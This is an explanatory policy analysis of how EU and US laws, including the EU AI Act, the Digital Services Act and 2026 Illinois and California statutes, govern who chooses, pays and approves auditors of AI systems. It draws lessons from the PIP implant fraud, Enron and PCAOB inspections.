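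The European Commission's *Article 31* sets out the independence rules. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system and of the provider's competitors. Independence from competitors protects the provider from having a rival read its files or delay its product. The notified body, its top managers and its assessors must not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that conflicts with their judgement. The body also needs liability insurance, unless its government takes on the liability.

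Article 31 has no income limits like the 10% and 20% ones in the EU's tobacco rules, so a firm could earn all its income from AI providers and still qualify. Earning 60% of its income from developers would therefore not disqualify the specialist evaluator, though it might have to stop advising them. Article 31 is stricter about consulting than the tobacco rules are.

EU law is less strict about industry ties in some other sectors. Under the rules for railway equipment in *Chapter VI Conformity Assessment Bodies*, an assessment body that belongs to a trade association can still qualify if it demonstrates that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. Article 31 has no such clause, and an assessment body owned by a group of AI developers would almost certainly fail its requirements.

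### Which AI systems need one

The AI Act requires conformity assessment only for systems that it classes as high-risk, and providers may assess most of those themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments together produce these routes:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Who picks the assessor | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other listed uses except biometrics | The provider | Nobody | 2 December 2027 |
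| Biometric system that fully follows official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric system | A notified body | The provider, with exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Depends on the law for that product | Usually the provider | 2 August 2028 |

If Tarn sells software that ranks job applicants, it does its own assessment, and no outsider examines the software before the sale. If it sells software that identifies faces in a crowd, how the software is assessed depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. These standards are late. If they still don't exist in December 2027, and the Commission has issued no substitute, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body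 to assess it.

For products, the amendments confirm that adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets manufacturers who follow standards assess themselves, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu criticise this dependence on product laws because the resulting classification does not properly account for risks specific to AI. They also doubt that some of the procedures suit AI. Their objection seems sound, because the older laws sort products by physical danger, and a lift stays in the same legal category even if its new control model is risky.

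The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards arrive. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so Tarn could avoid an assessment by launching in November 2027 and leaving the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

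Firms that already certify products such as medical devices may for now assess the AI in those products, if they have been checked against the main independence and competence rules. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act itself. Nobody can yet judge how well notified bodies assess AI under these rules, because no provider has had to use one.

### Why police systems are different

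A provider that needs a notified body for a biometric system may choose any of them. It has no choice if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, because a public supervisory authority then does the notified body's job. For police and immigration systems, this is normally the data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

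Legislators gave no reason for this in Article 43, but secrecy is an obvious one. To assess a police face-recognition system, an outsider may need to know whom the police are looking for and how. Another possible reason is to protect people whom the software mistakes for suspects. They had no part in buying it, and the police force that did may care more about catching suspects than about errors. A private assessor would hear mostly from a seller and a buyer who both want approval, while a data protection authority doesn't need either of them as a client.

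Other industries follow a similar pattern. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly American. Public bodies did more of the auditing when the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and the potential harm to outsiders was large. In aviation, officials help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only oversee the auditors.

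The study describes what governments do but didn't measure whether the audits worked, so the pattern might reflect habit as much as good judgment. But if those four conditions justify barring the audited party from choosing its auditor for police systems, they apply at least as strongly to frontier models. Auditing a frontier model involves highly sensitive secrets, the compute figures are hard to check, experts disagree about the risks, and most of the potential victims are neither buyers nor sellers. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. They would leave most governance and security audits, and tests without that access, to private firms under public oversight.

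Under the police exception, an authority replaces the notified body only where the provider would otherwise use one. A provider whose biometric system fully follows official standards can assess it internally, and nobody else has to examine it before the police start using it. The authority also has to investigate if a system it approved later misidentifies people, and a harsh finding would expose its own mistake.

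### Where the Commission picks and the provider pays

The 2026 amendments created a second exception that affects AI developers more directly. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) and most systems built into the largest online platforms. If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission instead of to a notified body. The Commission then has a notified body run the tests on its behalf. The provider pays that body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly.

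Suppose Tarn builds a high-risk face-recognition service on its own model. Tarn would pay for the assessment but wouldn't choose the assessor. A notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission, so it would gain little by passing the system to please Tarn. The notified body could still have Tarn as an ordinary client for something else, such as a medical device, and Article 31 wouldn't obviously prevent that.

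Few systems will take this route. For systems built on a company's own model, the AI Office's remit excludes those related to regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some that police and banks provide, which leaves mostly biometrics. But under EU AI law, a provider can now pay an assessor it did not choose, which undercuts the claim that paying for an audit naturally means choosing the auditor.

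### External evaluators under the code of practice

The AI Act does not require notified bodies for general-purpose models themselves. Providers must document their models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. According to *AI Audits*, a memo that compares audit rules, the code's signatories by September 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

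Under that chapter, a company should have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its model in addition to running its own tests. The company finds these evaluators, and it must give them enough access and resources and not interfere with their work. It then includes their results in its model report to the AI Office, or explains why there are none. The code also recommends regular outside security reviews.

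A company may skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 working days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

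Both exceptions are reasonable, but both give the company a lot of discretion. Under the first, the company itself compares the models, at least at first, and it could miss a difference that an outsider might have found. The second allows for the shortage of evaluators, but a company can make its own search fail. If Tarn offers two weeks of access, a low fee and a strict confidentiality contract, good evaluators may decline, and Tarn can report that nobody suitable came forward. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms the company offered and the replies it received.

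The code gives developers more freedom than the notified-body system does because no authority approves evaluators in advance. The European Union's 2026 amendments state that following such a code creates no presumption that a company has obeyed the law. The Commission can therefore reject a flattering evaluation, but it needs enough expert staff to know when it should.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

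The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines since 2023. Under Article 37, each company pays for an independent audit of how well it meets its duties, such as assessing the risk that its service spreads illegal content. It must give the auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors then give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditors' recommendations or justify not doing so.

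The company chooses its auditor, subject to these limits:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The same firm may not carry out these audits for more than ten consecutive years.
- The fee must not depend on the result.

The company has to find a firm that meets the conditions. No official has to license that firm first, but the Commission can dispute the company's choice later.

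The ban on success fees stops a company from paying its auditor a bonus for a pass, but the auditor can still gain from a false pass if it helps get the contract renewed. In the earlier toy example, Tarn paid its auditor a fixed $1 million a year, and the auditor still earned more from a false pass than from a truthful report, even after an expected penalty of $1 million.

The ten-year limit helps only near the end:

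| Audit just completed | Future fees under a ten-year limit | Future fees under a three-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | $9 million | $2 million |
| Second | $8 million | $1 million |
| Third | $7 million | None |
| Ninth | $1 million | – |
| Tenth | None | – |

Under a ten-year limit, honesty is clearly more profitable than a false pass only at the tenth audit. At the first audit, it would take a 45% chance of the example's $20 million penalty to make a false pass unprofitable, compared with 10% under a three-year limit. But a shorter limit forces the auditor to leave just when it has learned how Tarn works. It is also not enough to ensure honest audits. Gujarat's auditors misreported despite a three-year limit, perhaps because an auditor known for leniency could expect the next factory to hire it.

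Under the 2026 amendments, a very large platform's risk assessment and yearly audit are also the first check for problems with any AI system that is part of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate by itself afterwards.

### The implants that a notified body approved

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to an estimated 300,000 women in dozens of countries. It filled many of the implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants had ruptured. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

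PIP had a notified body throughout, and had chosen it itself: TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's design file and its quality system, meaning its procedures for making and checking implants. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone before each visit, and did. It never ordered tests on the implants or examined PIP's business records. The purchase records could have exposed PIP, because it was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

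A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Whether a patient could claim damages depended on national law. Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later that year, but in 2020 the same court accepted that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients.

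A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it. These cases are a weak deterrent to other notified bodies, because they show that a body might have to pay for a bad assessment, but only after a decade of legal argument.

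### Dependence or a narrow duty?

TÜV Rheinland's narrow duty to inspect can explain most of the failure at PIP, so the case doesn't quite prove that companies shouldn't choose their own auditors. If the French government had appointed TÜV Rheinland, paid it from taxes and given it the same instructions, its auditors would still have announced their visits, read the procedures and left the purchase records unchecked, and PIP would still have hidden the silicone. Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud or was lenient to keep PIP's business.

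Public agencies can also rely too much on a company's own evidence. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI, often using limited historical data. The agency has done so even though manufacturers can't choose or dismiss it.

Still, notified bodies' dependence on manufacturers may have made the effects of their narrow duty worse. The law at the time allowed unannounced visits and tests but didn't require them. A notified body that used these powers would have been more expensive and troublesome for its clients than a competitor that didn't, and manufacturers were free to pick the competitor. Optional checks are likely to become rare when companies choose their own auditors. An appointed body would have had less reason to avoid unannounced visits, though it might have skipped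 them to save time.

The EU responded mostly by widening the duty. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, a notified body must visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, it should also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a manufacturer buys or makes matches the number of devices it finishes, a check that could have exposed PIP without a factory visit.

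Manufacturers still choose their notified bodies, but the law makes it harder to shop around. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. It has to disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused, and notified bodies tell each other when a manufacturer withdraws. New rules also give a notified body 30 days to review an application and sign the contract, and 120 days to audit the quality system, according to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*. These limits give manufacturers certainty and leave notified bodies less room to compete on speed, but they may also rush an auditor who has found something odd.

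The AI Act applies only some of these lessons. Its procedure for notified bodies requires them to audit a provider's quality system periodically. They can see the training data, and in some cases the model itself, and must run their own tests if the provider's don't satisfy them. But the procedure doesn't require unannounced visits, and once a system has its certificate, further tests during the audits are optional. A medical device that contains AI still gets the unannounced visits that medical device law requires, but the AI Act's rules for biometric systems are closer to the law that PIP exploited.

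The check on materials has a close equivalent in compute auditing. PIP's purchases of medical gel didn't match its sales of implants, and a developer's chip-hours might not match its declared training runs. In both cases, the auditor compares two sets of records that a fraudster would have to falsify consistently. An AI audit law could require this comparison regardless of who picks the auditor, which would probably do more good than another clause telling auditors to be impartial.

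### What changed in financial audit after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron's managers could threaten to take away both kinds of work at once. Unlike PIP's notified body, Andersen had wide access to its client's accounts and staff, so a narrow duty to inspect explains much less of this failure.

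Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress considered forcing companies to change audit firms regularly but asked for a study instead, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Within the company, an audit committee of directors independent of management now hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. The finance chief, whose figures the auditor checks, is no longer supposed to decide whether to keep the auditor.

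The Act also bans auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial systems. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. This breaks up personal ties, but the firm keeps the client and the income. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

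Congress also replaced the profession's self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the biggest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Listed companies provide most of the board's funding through a compulsory fee, so no audit firm can reduce that funding by withholding business.

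An AI law could copy nearly all of this, but the audit committee would probably do less good. False accounts mainly hurt investors, and independent directors represent investors. If Tarn's model helps somebody carry out a large cyberattack, most of the victims will own no Tarn shares. A director could be entirely independent of Tarn's managers and still think a lenient safety auditor is good for shareholders. A committee would help if an executive wanted to hide a problem from the board, but it would help much less if the board preferred not to know.

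### Did inspecting the auditors help?

The best evidence comes from auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. The PCAOB oversees these auditors, but for years some governments, including China's, refused to let it inspect auditors on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

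Clients chose and paid every auditor in this comparison, so the result suggests that inspection can improve audits even when companies pick their auditors. The comparison wasn't randomised, so countries that let inspectors in may differ in other ways, such as how seriously their courts treat fraud. The extra warnings may also not have been accurate, though the fall in manipulated earnings makes that less likely.

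Inspection may also have pushed weak firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the reforms, and that these firms tended to be lower quality than those that stayed. Financial auditing had enough other firms to do the work, but if an AI law had the same effect on a field with a handful of specialists, losing even two mediocre firms might leave developers with nobody to hire.

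PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and about 39% of those inspected in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and having too little evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But financial auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards, two decades of inspections and real penalties. AI auditors are still working out what to test, so they are unlikely to do better at first.

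Inspection works badly if auditors know what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four biggest audit firms, paid a $50 million penalty after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They got the lists from current and former PCAOB employees and used them to review and improve the files beforehand. This was roughly what PIP did to its notified body. A regulator of AI auditors would need to keep its inspection plans secret, which is harder in a small field where inspectors, auditors and developers all used to work together.

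The small size of the field also makes it easier to inspect every audit. The PCAOB can inspect only a fraction of several thousand audits a year. If six frontier developers each had one annual audit, public inspectors could examine all six files, repeat some of the tests and compare the results. An auditor chosen by Tarn would then know that inspectors would check its work every year, and they would only need to keep secret which parts they planned to check.

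## What the AI audit laws and proposals of 2026 require

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but it won't license the auditors. California will register auditors and officially designate some of them, without requiring any developer to hire one. The developer picks its own auditor under both states' laws and under the White House accord.

| | Illinois Act | California's registry law (AB 1405) | California's IVO law (SB 813) | White House accord |
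|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No | Only by its own promise |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | Normally the developer | Normally the developer, at market rates and whatever the result | Left open |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | The state registers it but doesn't vouch for it | The state designates it | Nobody |
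| What counts as a conflict? | A financial interest of either party in the other | Any tie likely to impair objectivity, checking one's own work, some recent jobs | The state will write the criteria | Left open |
| Who sees the report? | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | The developer | The developer; the state learns about the IVO's methods and changes in its funding | Left open |

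California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws require less. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they could comply by describing very little. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this requirement a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois Act's audit rule applies to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied" with this part of the Act and describes any material deviations.

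The audit would therefore mostly check whether Tarn kept its own promises. If its framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release and Tarn allowed three days, the auditor should report a deviation, but three days might be enough if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing. The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor also has to consider whether what Tarn tells the public is true. But the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a separate section, and the audit covers incidents only as far as Tarn's framework does.

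The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, but nobody has to confirm this before the audit starts. A general consulting firm that once hired two such specialists could argue that it qualifies, and Tarn would be the first to judge that argument.

The Illinois General Assembly did better on what the report must contain. The lead auditor must sign it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and it must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. It must also explain the methods and what kind of information the auditor saw.

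Tarn then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, and it must describe and justify each removal as far as it safely can. The emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the Act allows redactions even if they ask for access to the report. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by these officials from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some. The Act should say plainly that the state can obtain unredacted reports. Officials who read only the redacted copy must trust Tarn's explanation of what it removed, and the Act gives the auditor no express right to dispute that explanation. METR has such a right under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic.

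### Does an audit fee break the Illinois rule?

A developer may not hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party", a term the Act doesn't define. The developer may "compensate a third party for its services" but "shall not condition any payment ...".

An auditor's $400,000 fee from Tarn can't be a forbidden financial interest unless it depends on the audit's result. The fee does give the auditor a financial interest in Tarn in the everyday sense, but the Act orders Tarn to retain an auditor and expressly lets it pay one. The law firm McDermott read the rule the same way before the governor signed the bill. Its *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* treats payment for the service as the only financial tie the rule permits.

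It also seems lawful for an auditor to assess Tarn while hoping to be paid for another audit next year. As under the EU's rules for large platforms, Tarn may not pay an auditor more for a pass, but it may replace one who fails it.

### A research contract, and some harder cases

Suppose Tarn hired an evaluation firm for $2 million in 2026 to build tests of its models' hacking skills, and wants the same firm as its auditor in 2028. The firm has finished the work and Tarn has paid in full. The Act's test is whether either party "has" an interest, and it sets no look-back period, so the old contract probably doesn't disqualify the firm. The contract would disqualify the firm if it still gave the firm a share of Tarn's profits.

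A research contract that is still running is harder to judge. On a narrow reading, "its services" means the audit, and Tarn may not pay the firm for anything else. On a broad reading, research is also a service, and Tarn may pay for both. The narrow reading fits better, because the sentence is in a paragraph about audits and goes on to discuss the audit's results. But even on that reading, a court would have to decide that a research contract is a financial interest *in* Tarn. Financial auditors usually reserve that phrase for things like shares and loans, and have separate rules for business relationships. Tarn could therefore reasonably argue that the contract is allowed under either reading.

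Readers of the audit report might never learn about the contract. The report has to disclose the conflicts of the people who worked on the audit and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts, but it doesn't have to list the firm's other work for Tarn.

California's registry law handles several of these cases differently. These conclusions are inferences from the wording of the two laws, and no court has tested them.

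| Tie between Tarn and its auditor | Illinois | California's registry law |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee for the audit | Allowed | Allowed if reasonable |
| A finished research contract | Probably allowed | Depends on whether it would impair objectivity; barred if the auditor would check its own work |
| A research contract still running | Unclear | Probably barred if it is large |
| The audit firm holds an index fund that includes Tarn | Barred on a literal reading | Probably allowed |
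| The lead auditor owns Tarn shares herself | Must be disclosed; not clearly barred | Probably barred |
| The lead auditor ran Tarn's safety tests six months ago | Must be disclosed as a conflict; not barred | Barred if the audit covers those tests |
| One investor owns 30% of both companies | Not barred | Probably barred |

The Illinois rule is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. It sets no minimum size for a holding, so a trivial one could disqualify a large audit firm. But it refers to "the third party", which is normally the firm, so it may not cover shares owned by the person who writes the findings. It also doesn't cover an investor who owns shares in both the auditor and the developer, because neither company owns any of the other. Even shares in Tarn's parent company might not be covered, because the conflict rule doesn't mention affiliates, although the Act includes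 their revenue in the test for whether a developer is large.

It is also unclear whether free access to models, such as the access METR accepted from OpenAI, would count as a financial interest. An Illinois auditor could more easily defend access it needed for the audit, as a working tool, than credits it could spend on its own research.

From January 2027, large privately owned developers must tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, and who did in the previous five years. Officials could use that list to look for investors who also own the auditor, though the audit clause doesn't require the auditor to disclose its owners. The state's emergency agency can recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report, first due in January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

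### The California bill that Newsom signed

California's SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, the work that an earlier draft gave to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that the commission was part of that draft. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says the law creates the commission, but the signed text further down the same page does not include it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, as its author announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

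The earlier draft also provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard". In the signed version, a covered audit examines only the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An investigation like METR's at OpenAI would probably fall outside that definition, so an unregistered group could still conduct one.

SB 813 requires the agency to write criteria for IVOs and a procedure for suspending them or ending their designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough experts, whether financial relationships could affect its judgment, and whether it has "no operational or management dependence" on the company or its affiliates. The agency doesn't have to make each of these a pass-or-fail test. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will help it identify standards. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, but Codentify is a reason to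 be wary of standards that companies have already developed themselves.

The legislature gave developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues Tarn over harm from its model, a court can treat an audit under the IVO standards as relevant, though not conclusive. A clean report is therefore valuable to Tarn, which may lead it to prefer an auditor who will write one.

### The registry law and its exemption for accountants

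Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or carries out a covered audit in California must be registered from 2029. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, certifications, standard procedures and a description of its services. The state doesn't test the auditor's competence, and the registry must carry a notice that listing is not an endorsement.

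Registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If Tarn withheld six months of logs, the report should mention it. This helps guard against selective disclosure, but the auditor gives the report to Tarn, and the law doesn't require Tarn to publish it or send it to the state.

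The bill's conflict rules weakened in some respects as it moved through the legislature. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply to the company as soon as that work ends. The legislature kept a 12-month rule for people moving from the company to the auditor, but it covers only those who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it.

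The law treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its independence standards if they follow the accounting profession's own independence rules. This avoids subjecting them to two sets of rules, and the profession's rules are probably stricter than California's on some points. But they would also be treated as meeting any standards the agency adopts later. If California restored the 12-month ban by regulation in 2030, the ban would apply to a small evaluator but apparently not to a large accounting firm doing the same audit.

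Soon after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The agency now has to publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The criteria should exist before Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028. A developer could then hire a California IVO for its Illinois audit to show that the auditor is competent, though it would not have to. This would partly make up for Illinois's lack of licensing.

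### What California's experts recommended in November

The executive order also asked a group of experts whether California should go further. One option was to place an IVO permanently inside each frontier company. Another, according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), was to have independent third parties write the developers' safety plans. Under AB 1405, an auditor who had written Tarn's plan could not then audit it, so this option would require two outside firms per developer, and such firms are scarce.

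On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford. They want California to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

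They also recommend that the state license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The outlet quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. If California adopted all of this, audits would become compulsory and developers might lose the power to choose their auditors, a few months after the legislature decided otherwise on both points.

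The experts recommend a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This could discourage thorough audits. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, Tarn would pay $50,000 on a $500,000 audit of one model and $300,000 on a $3 million audit of the whole company. Tarn can already limit scrutiny by buying a small audit, and the surcharge would increase the savings from doing so. A charge based on the developer's revenue could raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

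California has not enacted any of these recommendations. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, but the statement that Jefferson Public Radio quotes doesn't mention assigning auditors. Anthropic responded favorably to independent evaluation in general.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

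Connecticut is running a pilot with at most five IVOs, AI Frontiers reported. Officials can supervise a small group more easily, and they could read every report that five firms produce. But conflicts of interest would shrink the group further. Suppose one of the five built Tarn's safety tests, another is negotiating a research contract with Tarn, and a third has just hired Tarn's head of security. Only two could audit Tarn without an obvious conflict, and if one of them were fully booked, Tarn and the state would have to accept the other.

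A pilot could take advantage of the small number of firms by having two IVOs audit the same developer and comparing their findings. This would reveal differences in strictness that would not show up in a single audit.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. Its legislature told a joint commission to recommend how to license auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for audit laws and advised legislators on several of them.

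The main bill in Congress on outside verification is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others introduced it in July (MLex, 2026). According to Jefferson Public Radio, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new text would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. It would also leave stronger state laws in place. Without a binding standard, a verifier has to judge Tarn against something else, such as Tarn's own framework or a voluntary guideline. An expert could still find serious faults, but would have a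 harder time showing that Tarn had broken a rule.

The FRONTIER Act could also affect audits in Illinois. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state's emergency agency has designated. To be designated, the federal law must, among other things, require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. If Congress made audits optional, or let developers meet the requirement with their own tests, the agency would have no basis for designating the law, and the Illinois audit requirement would still apply.

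### The accord and the companies' own promises

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. NPR notes that outside evaluators still lack uniform rules and deal with the companies from a weaker position.

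The wording would permit very different arrangements. Tarn could hire a specialist for a year, give it full access to its logs and let it publish everything. Tarn could also pay a consulting firm to read policies for two weeks, then keep the report private. Neither would clearly break the promise, even if the consulting firm owned Tarn shares, because the accord doesn't define independence. In Illinois, Tarn could not have hired a firm that owned its shares, and it would have had to publish something.

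In September, Amodei went further than the accord by promising to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). By mid-October, Anthropic had six METR researchers in its offices, and OpenAI had promised details of its own contracts within weeks. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

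Embedded evaluators may learn more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they can notice a problem while it is still developing. But they would satisfy the Illinois Act only if they also checked compliance with its requirements and wrote the report it prescribes. A developer might want to hire the same group for both jobs because it would already know where to look, but the group might also have helped shape the practices it was auditing. California has a rule against auditors checking their own work, but Illinois does not.

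Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the underlying problem is that nobody has settled who will pay for this work. Anthropic could get six people from METR, which relies mostly on donations, but a dozen developers seeking permanent teams probably could not all find evaluators on those terms.

### The case for starting with loose rules

Loose rules make some sense while people are still learning how to audit frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. A detailed standard written today could therefore require auditors to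 run tests that don't work.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants evaluation science and practice to advance alongside longer-term standards. Its members would benefit from a long wait for binding rules, but its argument is sound for test methods. Strict entry rules for auditors would also exclude some of the few existing specialists. If Illinois had barred anyone who had worked for a developer in the previous five years, the best-qualified people might have been unable to lead its first audits.

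Business groups in California cited the shortage of standards as a reason to wait. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards and ways to judge auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. She has a point about false reassurance, since customers may mistake a registration number for a seal of approval despite the notice on the website. But a registry is also one of the cheapest ways to find out who is doing audits and which methods they use, and a state would need that information before it could write good standards.

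### How weak rules become permanent

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. They expect California's early design choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and note that its 2025 law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. An ambiguous phrase like "financial interest" could spread to other states in the same way.

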